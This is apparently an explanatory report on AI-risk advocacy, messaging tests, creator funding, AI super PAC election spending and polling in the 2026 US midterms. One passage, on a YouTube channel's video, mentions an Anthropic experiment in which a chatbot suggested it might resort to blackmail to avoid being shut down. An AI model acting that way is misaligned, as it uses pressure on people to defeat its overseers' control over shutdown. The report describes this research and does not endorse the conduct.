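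The institute's published script begins with manual work and care: "our hands built America – hands that carve, shape, teach and care". According to the narration, tools have always helped Americans work faster but could never replace them, because no machine takes pride in its work or can raise a child to be good. The script ends by asking that the hands that built the country build what comes next.

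The writers chose work and children, subjects that do well in message tests, and combined them with nonpartisan patriotism. A carpenter and a nurse can both recognise themselves in the script. Its claim is about what people are worth, so viewers don't have to accept any forecast about technology. It does not mention extinction or superintelligence, or ask for any particular law.

The institute has been more specific with other audiences. In a full-page advertisement, the Future of Life Institute (2024) asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, an AI safety bill, which he vetoed. The institute also called for a prohibition on superintelligence less than four months before Protect What's Human began.

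The word "replace" connects the script to those older concerns. The institute's 2023 letter asked whether people should build minds that might "replace us", and the script says that tools never replaced the people who held them. Viewers will probably think of their jobs, while the letter also referred to humanity as a whole. The script differs from the institute's main fear in another respect. It reassures viewers that machines lack something important, whereas people who fear superintelligence expect machines to surpass humans at nearly everything.

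The people who spoke for the campaign at its launch came somewhat closer to the subject. Megan Garcia, who sued an AI chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, said the technology had to come "back under human control before it's too late". The Future of Life Institute says on its website that the campaign seeks regulation to keep AI "safe and under our control". People who look up the campaign will find the idea of losing control, but in milder words than the institute has used elsewhere.

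### One cause, several messages

The Alliance for Secure AI, a Washington nonprofit founded in 2025, chose different messages for different political audiences. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, was an early Tea Party organiser and later ran Republican campaigns. The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) describes two advertisements from a six-figure campaign that began around Washington on 30 June 2025. The Senate voted the next day to remove the moratorium on state AI laws, so the most important viewers may have been a few hundred politicians and their staff.

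The campaign used a podcast clip in which Senator Ted Cruz, who was then leading the effort to stop states from regulating AI, asks Elon Musk about the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity". The clip let conservatives hear the most extreme version of the risk from a senator they already trusted, so a message tailored to an audience can still mention extinction. The Alliance also runs a website that counts jobs lost to AI, and in November 2026 it joined other nonprofits in suing AI companies to freeze new models, warning of catastrophe.

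Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, aimed its advertisements at voters in a single congressional district. MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* describes advertisements about children and civil rights that asked Lori Trahan's constituents to call her and sign a petition. These requests gave constituents a clearer next step than Protect What's Human gave its viewers.

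Candidates can also spread the message if someone gives them the language. The Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms* suggests campaign language on five issues. The first four are giving the public a say over AI, jobs, companies' liability for harmful products, and chatbots that manipulate children. Catastrophic risk appears only under the fifth, secrecy at AI companies, but the lines for candidates there are about firms that "grade their own homework" and cars that need working brakes. The guide also suggests that candidates refuse donations from AI companies.

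The centre became known for criticising social media, and harm to children has long been one of its main concerns, so it is not using the subject to promote another. The choice of issue matters because the centre proposes different solutions for each. On jobs, it proposes tax breaks for firms that keep workers, retraining, and benefits for people who lose their jobs. On secrecy, it proposes mandatory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Someone who fears losing control of AI would care far more about the secrecy proposals, but a candidate who reads the guide to learn what voters like may take up only the jobs proposals.

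### Saying that everyone could die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, want an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. They put their message in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts their approach to publicity with that of more cautious campaigners, who think moderate language keeps them on good terms with academia, industry and government. MIRI thinks the public is tired of focus-grouped phrases and might respond to a clear and frightening case. The reviewer observes that each side sincerely believes its own message and also happens to think it is better public relations.

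The book is short, about 60,000 words, and Soares says in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that they wrote it for a broad audience. Sympathisers treated its release as a campaign. In *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a MIRI employee asked readers to order early, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies advertisement design*, volunteers discussed their competition entries. Early orders help a book reach the bestseller lists, which gives journalists a reason to invite the authors. MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies release day* (2025) includes praise from people outside computing, such as Emma Sky of Yale's Jackson School, who called the warning "stark and urgent".

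*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a *New York Times* bestseller, and the *New Yorker* and the *Guardian* named it one of the year's best books, according to the publisher's description on Apple Books. On its page about the book, PauseAI announced readings in four countries where people could discuss it and support a treaty. Soares also kept speaking about the book, and Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

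A book has room to answer objections, unlike a television advertisement. But people who buy a book with this title, or go to a reading organised by PauseAI, have already shown an interest in the subject. The book's success is good evidence that a frank message can find an audience and attract press coverage, but weaker evidence that it would persuade a typical voter.

Film can reach people who would not read the book. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from superhuman AI, had 5.8 million YouTube views by April 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues cite earlier films that raised public concern, including *An Inconvenient Truth*, on climate change, and *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war. *The Day After* fits their argument poorly because it made an impression by showing mass death. They reply that nuclear war was not abstract to its viewers, who had seen pictures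 of Hiroshima and, in many cases, remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, campaigners need a real event that people can picture, and Engagious may have found one in the Hugging Face incident.

### Online video and the price of attention

ControlAI found it hard to attract viewers on its own. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that all the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 received just over 8,000 views. One paid collaboration with an established creator received 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science channel SciShow received 1.8 million. Sponsorship also lets a campaign benefit from viewers' trust in a presenter, though the presenter may not fully agree with its message. Hank Green of SciShow said that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would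 kill us", but that he wants viewers to hear a range of opinions.

Other groups pay creators to develop their own material on the subject. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects through its media accelerator by April 2026, and the application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley brought together about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their output to be about AI's effects on society. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly discusses AI in relation to work. Her audience is about 70% women, is spread across Africa, Britain and the United States, and may include people who would ignore a researcher in San Francisco.

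Specialist channels have to compete for clicks too. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the paper. It then reached 10 million views.

Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), tried to work out what donors get for their money. Marcus Abramovitch wrote it with Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform that funds such projects. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

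quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the value of the audience. It is 1 for an average person in the world and higher for people with influence or at a turning point in their careers. Qf is how well a video conveys something important, on a scale where the average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber, scores 1. Qm is how closely the message matches what the funder wants people to hear, from −1 to 1. Dividing the total quality-adjusted minutes by the cost, including the creator's time, gives quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

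Abramovitch estimated that people had watched Miles's own channel for 31.6 million minutes, assuming they saw a third of each video on average. He put the cost at $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million, which gives 31.6 minutes per dollar. He valued the audience at 12, and Qf is 1 by definition. For a funder who fully agrees with Miles, Qm is also 1, so the result is about 380 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch thinks good channels generally produce 150 to 300.

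Abramovitch compares this with a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement that reaches 120 million people for $8 million, or about 8 minutes of viewing per dollar. He gives the American audience a weight of 3, which raises the figure to 24. Miles's channel delivers about four times as many minutes per dollar as the Super Bowl advertisement without weights, and sixteen times as many with them. The additional factor of four comes from Abramovitch's opinion of who is watching.

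He based that opinion on asking about fifty people which AI safety creators they watched. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of his videos. This is a good argument for Miles if the aim is to recruit researchers. A campaign that wants votes would need to weight viewers differently, since a retired nurse in Maine has the same vote as a computer science student there, and viewers outside the United States have no vote.

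The raw data are also uncertain. In the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the same estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a creator of short videos objected that Abramovitch had undercounted his viewing time by a factor of ten and overstated his costs. He calculated 389 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, compared with Abramovitch's 18. Abramovitch insisted on counting unpaid work, which put the cost at $26,000 instead of the creator's $8,000. If the creator is right about viewing time and Abramovitch is right about cost, the figure is about 120. A donor could reasonably rank the channel near the top or near the bottom, depending on whose figures she used.

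A commenter called lucia made a more basic objection, that the estimate measures consumption rather than any change in the world. The score would not fall if a viewer watched for ten minutes and disagreed throughout, already agreed as a long-time subscriber, or was convinced but voted on another issue, such as grocery prices. By ControlAI's own numbers, few viewers seem to go on to act. At one point its *Fighting to keep humanity in control* listed more than 150 million views and 50,000 messages to lawmakers, or about one message for every 3,000 views, and some of those messages surely came from people who had not seen a video.

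Even so, funders have started to justify spending by viewer minutes. Mox's *The Creator Fellowship* advertises a three-month programme for twenty creators on the grounds that a dollar buys about 120 viewer minutes. That is a fair reason to prefer online video to other ways of getting attention, but a funder would also need to know what people do after watching to prefer it to local chapters or lobbying.

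### Should campaigns lead with jobs and children?

Trippenbach and colleagues make the fullest case for starting with everyday harms. They argue that people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to things that affect their own lives. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed low through the open letters and summits of 2023, while news of teenagers' suicides after conversations with chatbots brought a surge of interest, including in AI regulation. They admit that their psychological claims are borrowed from other fields and that they have not tested them on AI.

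They argue that political pressure over everyday harms can produce laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. A legislator angry about a suicide linked to a chatbot might require testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, and regulators could apply the same powers to more dangerous systems. The researchers call this "spillover" but acknowledge that a campaign might win only age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public without addressing the larger danger.

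Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who opposes much AI regulation, objects to the practice of testing messages on the public. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them, and is more troubled by organisations that use surveys to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He compares these organisations with oil companies that stoked fear of nuclear power, which he blames for millions of deaths from air pollution. Ng has an interest in keeping his opponents focused on extinction, since he believes the public has largely rejected that argument. But a voter who disagrees with his politics could still share his complaint. If the people paying for an advertisement about work mainly fear extinction, she might want to know that before deciding whether to trust them.

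Like Humans in Control, campaigners who prefer the direct approach worry that supporters recruited through messages about present harms will push for policies that do nothing about loss of control. Voters who join over jobs might be satisfied with retraining grants, and those who join over electricity bills might be satisfied with a ban on data centres.

The best defence of Protect What's Human is that the institute does care about jobs and children, has never concealed its fear of superintelligence, and simply chose which of its honest reasons to put first, as advertisers routinely do. Engagious also found that participants supported all six safety rules it proposed, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners can win support for the right rules without first convincing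 people that humanity might die out. But the defence works only if campaigners ask for those rules, and the published script of Protect What's Human includes no such request.

Supporters of the direct approach can fairly reply that message tests favour ideas people already understand, and that extinction from AI needs more explanation than one survey sentence can give. In a pilot study, Noah Wilson had people read a three-minute article on superintelligence, and 52% said afterwards that they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. People often report the change they think a researcher wants, so the true figure is probably lower. Trippenbach and colleagues also ran their test nine months before the Hugging Face incident, which might lead people to rank existential risk higher if the test were repeated.

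Direct messages can also discourage people from acting. The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, tested different ways of discussing AI on 8,255 Americans (*Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026). Its report *Framing the Social Implications of AI* advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm. The report mainly concerns bias and fairness, so its advice may not fully apply to campaigns about AI risk, but a voter who concludes that everyone will die whatever she does has little reason to write to her senator. The same could be true of someone who hears that AI will certainly take her job.

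The published tests offer stronger evidence for opening with present harms than for leaving out catastrophic ones. Engagious's second script went on to catastrophe and kept conservatives listening, but it ran longer than a 30-second advertisement. A 30-second advertisement could still talk about work and children and then ask for independent testing of the most powerful systems, which would at least tell viewers what the sponsor wants.

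## Election spending and candidates who ran on AI safety

Protect What's Human and the books and videos about extinction are meant to change what the public thinks about AI. Super PACs can instead try to influence politicians directly.

### Rewarding allies and warning everyone else

Single-issue committees usually advertise for their allies and against a few chosen opponents. Other politicians see what happens to those opponents and may decide that a bill isn't worth the risk. This deterrence is cheap because one well-publicised defeat can influence hundreds of legislators without the committee spending money on their races.

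Molly White, a writer who tracks technology money in American elections, thinks a major aim of the AI committees was "sending a message to other candidates". In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), she says that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, quotes a similar view from Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress. He says the industry's committee wants politicians to know that they will become targets if they push for regulation without its input, while the pro-regulation side wants them to know that they can count on its help.

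The AI industry took this approach from cryptocurrency companies. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that crypto committees spent $132.9 million in 2024, including $40.1 million on the Ohio Senate race, in which the Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his seat. Fairshake, the largest committee, claimed credit for his defeat, and Congress later passed a law on stablecoins, a kind of digital currency. In 2026 the industry spent another $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, but he won. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) notes that much of Fairshake's leverage depends on legislators fearing it, so Brown's win may also weaken its influence over other legislators.

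### Where the money came from

The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025 and wants a single national framework for AI in place of separate state laws. One of its two strategists, Josh Vlasto, used to be Fairshake's spokesman, and the other, Zac Moffatt, is a Republican digital strategist, according to HR News (2026). *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that Leading the Future had paid out roughly $52 million by early November, including $20 million each to two other super PACs, Think Big, which is for Democrats, and American Mission, which is for Republicans.

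The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that by April 2026 it claimed more than $140 million, including its affiliates. Filings show that its main committee took in much less, $50.3 million in 2025 and $25 million in the next three months. In July, White's database, Tech Influence Watch, listed $75.1 million for the committee. Three gifts of about $25 million each would account for almost all of that: one from the investor Marc Andreessen, one from the investor Ben Horowitz, and one from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna.

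Koltai attributes the full $125 million to election filings. But if the main committee had received that much and paid out $52 million, it would have had about $73 million left. It ended the election with just over $20 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The larger totals probably include pledges or money that went directly to affiliates.

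Public First Action, the pro-regulation nonprofit that Brad Carson runs with the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart, also has a super PAC that supports Democrats, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and one that supports Republicans, Defending Our Values PAC. A third committee, Public First PAC, gives money to both parties. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, saying that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments made AI policy (WYSU, 2026). CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) still gave the $20 million figure on 9 July. Later reports give $40 million because they include a second gift.

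Anthropic gave Public First Action money on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. Public First Action passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs, according to Koltai's figures. If the nonprofit kept to the condition, that $24.3 million came from other, undisclosed donors. The condition probably matters less than it appears to, because a large gift for public education lets a nonprofit save its unrestricted donations for campaigning. Critics also ask whether the gift gives Anthropic influence over the safety movement's agenda.

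Some donors to the super PACs are public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

The two networks spend against each other, but their policy positions overlap. Both want some rules, especially to protect children. Carson told CNBC that preempting state laws would be a natural part of a comprehensive federal law, and Vlasto denied opposing state laws in general. They mainly disagree about how much Congress should require of AI companies before it overrides the states.

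Smaller groups joined during the year. Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC, in June with support from technology workers. It campaigns against politicians close to the industry and wants strong safety rules. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, supported Republican candidates for the Senate. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that Innovation Council Action, which opposes regulation, had pledged around $100 million. White found that all AI committees together had spent less than that on congressional races by election day.

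### How much they spent

Published totals differ mainly because they stop at different dates and cover different groups. CNBC counted at least $44 million from the two main networks by the end of June, while Rogelberg reported more than $50 million from all AI committees at about the same time. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counted $50.7 million from the two networks over the whole primary season. By 26 October, the networks had spent another $8.5 million on the general election, bringing their total to about $59 million. White's total on 3 November was $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The $20 million difference came from the smaller groups and from the last week of the campaign.

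White also reports that $50.2 million of this money helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. Her count appears to include spending for or against candidates in Democratic primaries, and one New York primary accounted for about $27 million. Without that primary, AI committees would have spent slightly more to help Republicans than Democrats.

### Why the advertisements rarely mentioned AI

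Most of the advertisements this money bought could have come from any political committee. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big and American Mission are both funded by Leading the Future. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, while American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees also used opposite messages about Trump to support a Republican and a Democrat in Texas. None of these advertisements mentioned AI.

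The Texas Tribune reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 on another advertisement for Gober, in which the closest reference to AI was his support for technology investment to "defeat China".

A committee trying to elect a candidate campaigns on whatever issues persuade the voters who decide the race. In a party primary, those are usually Trump, taxes or drug prices, since few people choose a candidate because of AI. The candidate will know who helped even if the committee never mentions AI. A committee on the industry's side has another reason to avoid the subject, because arguing for lighter rules on an unpopular technology could hurt its candidate.

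Super PACs may also want to avoid drawing attention to their funders. In The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* (2026), Ravi Mangla of the Working Families Party says that attacks "tend to backfire" when voters learn who paid for them. Mangla has an interest in saying this because his party is a target of such attacks, but the committees' names suggest that they share his view, since few viewers could guess the aims of a group called Jobs and Democracy PAC.

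Public First's avoidance of AI is harder to explain, since Carson believed most of the public agreed with him. His strategists may have doubted that people who agreed with them about AI would base their votes on it. A voter could have watched both networks' advertisements all year and learned nothing about AI risk. The spending did far more to make AI an issue once journalists started reporting on it, as they did in New York.

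### The primary in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who had once worked for the data company Palantir, wrote the RAISE Act. His original bill would have required outside safety reviews before developers released new models, according to Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?*. Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties. When Representative Jerry Nadler decided to retire from his safely Democratic Manhattan seat, Bores ran to replace him, and Leading the Future made Bores its first target. The group supported the final law, but CNBC reports that it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger version.

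Leading the Future had spent more than $4 million against Bores when Transformer wrote about the race, and more than $8.1 million by the end, according to Stan. The groups that supported him spent much more, though estimates vary. HR News gives $13.2 million for Public First's network and Stan gives about $15 million, but neither explains the difference. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that three AI committees spent nearly $19 million to support him. Sledge puts total spending by both sides at $21.3 million and Rogelberg puts it at $27 million, because Sledge counted only the two main networks.

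Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, on 23 June. With 85% of votes counted, Lasher had 39.1% and Bores had 35%. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was third with 11%. Nadler and Hochul supported Lasher, and a super PAC with money from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him. Rogelberg describes Lasher as the favourite.

Leading the Future set out to keep Bores out of Congress, and he lost by about four points. One interpretation is that the attack worked, since $8 million of hostile advertising could plausibly produce that margin.

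Bores's supporters think the attack helped his campaign. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, says that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". He adds that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

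Calvin is right that Bores rose a long way, but the attacks are only one possible cause. Committees supporting him spent more than twice as much as his attackers, and candidates usually become better known during a campaign. The attacks may also have both helped and hurt him, bringing him press coverage and allies while turning some of the people who saw them against him.

The attack did little to advance the industry's policies, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies that he would not take his cues "from either of you". Public First was disappointed too. Kovacevich said it had wanted to claim credit for electing a champion of AI regulation.

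Lasher's views don't show whether the attack will deter other legislators. A legislator considering a safety bill may care more about her own career than about who holds the seat, so losing to someone who agrees with her would be little comfort. But she may also notice that the attacks helped turn a state legislator into a national figure. Several candidates that year decided that opposing AI money would help them.

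### Candidates in Michigan, Utah and Colorado

Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, proposed an unusually detailed AI agenda while seeking the Democratic nomination for the US Senate. She wanted companies that automate jobs to pay for retraining and apprenticeships, and companies that use AI to pay a "token tax" that would help fund food aid and health care. She also proposed requiring human involvement in hiring decisions, health care and military technology, tightening controls on AI chip exports, and creating a process for outside or government review of the most advanced models before release. She told Transformer that this work "starts to touch at some more of the existential questions". She had talked to researchers at AI companies while preparing the plan, and Anthropic employees had donated to her campaign.

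Her rival Abdul El-Sayed focused on data centres, which he said could raise electricity bills, make the power supply less reliable and contaminate tap water. El-Sayed won the nomination and then beat the Republican Mike Rogers for the seat in November, although Alliance for a Better Future spent just over $1 million supporting Rogers. Primary voters therefore chose a candidate who talked about the local effects of data centres over one with a plan for advanced AI. This is weak evidence against campaigning on AI safety, because El-Sayed was also the progressive candidate, and Democrats had many other reasons to prefer one or the other.

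Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who objected to a three-year block on state AI rules, won his state Senate contest on the day Bores lost. Earlier in 2026, the White House had pressed him to drop his AI transparency bill. He refused, and he made the money from AI super PACs and technology billionaires an issue in his campaign. His result suggests that a Republican can defy both the White House and the industry on AI and still win, at least in Utah. However, the pressure on him was not comparable to the advertising that Bores faced, and he may have won for reasons unrelated to AI.

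The pro-regulation side's best result was probably Manny Rutinel's win over the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, in a competitive Colorado district. Rutinel had supported state AI laws as a Colorado legislator and made that record central to his campaign for Congress. You Can Push Back, a super PAC that focuses mainly on AI regulation and has money from the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, spent $977,000 to help him in the primary. Public First's network spent $600,000 against Evans. But Democrats won competitive seats across the country in the same election, so Rutinel might have won without the outside spending or his focus on AI.

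### What a high win rate means

CNBC found that by early July, Leading the Future had backed 26 candidates whose primaries had taken place, and 25 of them had won (96%). Candidates backed by Public First had won 10 of 11 races (91%), with Bores the only one to lose. These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because a committee can choose to back candidates who would win anyway.

It is hard to tell from a committee's win rate alone whether its spending was effective. Suppose a committee backs 50 candidates. Without the committee's help, 40 of them are in safe seats and have a 98% chance of winning, and the other ten have a 50% chance. If the committee's advertisements have no effect, it can expect about 39 wins in the safe seats and five in the close races, a win rate of 88%. If the advertisements raise the chances in every close race from 50% to 60%, it can expect one more win, and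 its rate rises to 90%. An equally effective committee that spent its money only on the ten close races could expect to gain the same extra seat, but its win rate would be 60%.

Fairshake's 2026 results follow this pattern. A spokesman claimed victories in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) groups the races by how competitive they were. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, about what chance would produce. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent supported the losing side.

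AI industry spending also looks less successful when measured by dollars instead of candidates. After the March primaries, Leading the Future claimed victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and crypto industries had "spent big and lost often" in the same Illinois primaries. Leading the Future spent more than $1.1 million there on Melissa Bean, who won, and $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. White's *Election results* page covers earlier primary spending by both industries in 88 seats that were on the November ballot. The committees achieved their goal in 80 of them, or 91%, but only 72% of the money went to the winning side.

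In November, Leading the Future did badly in close races. American Mission and a related super PAC, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost. American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each supporting the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost. Several Republicans backed by Public First lost as well, though the group did better with Democrats, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

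These defeats do not prove that the advertisements failed. Most of the money for Graham arrived in the last weeks because her seat, which Republicans had considered safe, seemed to be in danger. Committees often send emergency money to weak candidates, who lose more often than others. 2026 was also a bad year for Republicans.

Money may matter more in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels and often know little about the candidates. In Montana's Republican primary, a super PAC with money from Leading the Future's donors spent $877,000 on advertisements for Flint, who beat Al Olszewski by 30 points. "I got crushed," Olszewski said in Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Flint also had Trump's endorsement, so the result does not show what effect the advertisements had.

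### The retreat after the primaries

Five days before the election, Sledge reported in the Intercept that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He used election filings and independent ratings of how close each race was. According to his more detailed figures, relayed by HR News, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, 31% of it in competitive races, and Public First had spent $1.1 million. Leading the Future's spending in competitive races was therefore about $2.3 million, or 4% of everything the two networks had spent by then, and part of Public First's money would account for the rest of the 5%.

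Stan reports that Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It could have spent much more, since its network still had $34 million in late October.

The campaign-finance observers Sledge interviewed think the industry realised how unpopular it had become. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". UA.News reports that Leading the Future instead explains the drop in spending by saying it considered primaries a better place to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. This makes sense for the many districts where the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress, and it would mean the network had planned at least part of the drop.

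But some of its supporters also seem to have lost confidence. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Public First may simply have run short of money. After New York, its three super PACs had only about $2.1 million left in total, and they depended on the nonprofit for more.

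Guardrails Alliance, by contrast, spent heavily in the general election. It spent more than $1 million each on opposing Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and Flint, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Both lost, but as with the industry's efforts to punish selected opponents, it is uncertain whether the spending caused the result.

### Turning the money into a liability

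Candidates with less money can try to make an issue of an opponent's donors. McMorrow talked about Leading the Future at campaign events before it had spent anything in her race. "Telling people what the money is makes that money toxic," she told Transformer. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline" and beat her. After the election, Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

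Most people who praise this tactic have used it or work for groups that promote it. Andrews won in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere, and Bores lost. Exit polls offer some evidence of how much voters cared about AI, but cannot isolate what they thought of its donors.

The tactic depends on someone linking blandly named committees to their donors, which several public trackers do. AI Money Watch, launched by the progressive group Demand Progress, uses election filings to show whom Leading the Future supports and opposes. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* (2026) reports that the tracker covered 21 races at launch. AI Money Watch does not cover Public First. White's Tech Influence Watch covers both networks and the crypto industry, and the publication Transformer runs a tracker that separates "pro-innovation" from "pro-safety" spending.

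A volunteer also built a voter guide that combines filings with news reports and endorses nobody. The announcement, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, reports that AI companies and investors had contributed roughly $185 million to the midterms. White's figure of $79 million is lower because it counts only what committees had spent for or against congressional candidates.

Trackers can show only what committees report, so they miss Public First Action's donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises the Intercept's investigation, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Voters have to look for a tracker, and those who do probably care about AI already. Trackers may reach more people through journalists and rival candidates,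 who can repeat the figures in news stories and debates.

Making AI money a political liability can also hurt the pro-regulation side. Lasher presented himself as independent of both companies, although one of them had financed a group that wants much the same laws as he does. The trackers describe that group differently. Transformer classifies Public First's spending as "pro-safety", while Tech Influence Watch says that Jobs and Democracy PAC supports "pro-artificial intelligence industry candidates". A voter who wants strict AI laws could look up the same committee on both sites and get opposite impressions of whether its support is a reason to vote for a candidate.

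## What polls say about AI risk

Brad Carson claimed that 85% of public sentiment was on his side. A pollster can get a figure close to that, or one below 30%, depending on the question. Campaigners and journalists often treat four different questions as one: whether people worry about AI in general, whether they think it could threaten human survival, whether they want more regulation, and whether they would pause or ban the development of superintelligence. Someone who worries about her personal data and wants stricter rules may never have thought about human extinction.

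### General concern

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The latest results come from its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally.

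The concerned share was 37% in 2021, when the question was worded slightly differently, and 38% in December 2022. It reached 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Almost all of the rise came in the months after ChatGPT's release, long before anyone bought television advertisements about AI. The later campaigns may still have changed what people worry about or how strongly, but Pew's question measures neither.

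Much of this concern is about jobs and personal information rather than losing control of AI. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports another Pew survey, of 5,119 adults in February, in which 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure.

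Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39% of respondents chose more harm in 2026, 52% chose equal amounts, and 9% chose more good. The share choosing more harm rose from 31% in 2025, returning to about its 2023 level of 40%.

A poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found a much larger share of people critical of AI than Gallup's did, but a smaller gap between critics and supporters. Of the 2,545 adults polled on 9–13 October 2026, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That is a gap of 15 points, compared with 30 in Gallup's poll. Hardly anyone took a middle position, presumably because the question did not offer one. If the two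 questions were otherwise equivalent, about two-thirds of Gallup's middle group would have leaned towards "good" if they had to choose. This is only a rough estimate, because the polls were months apart and worded differently.

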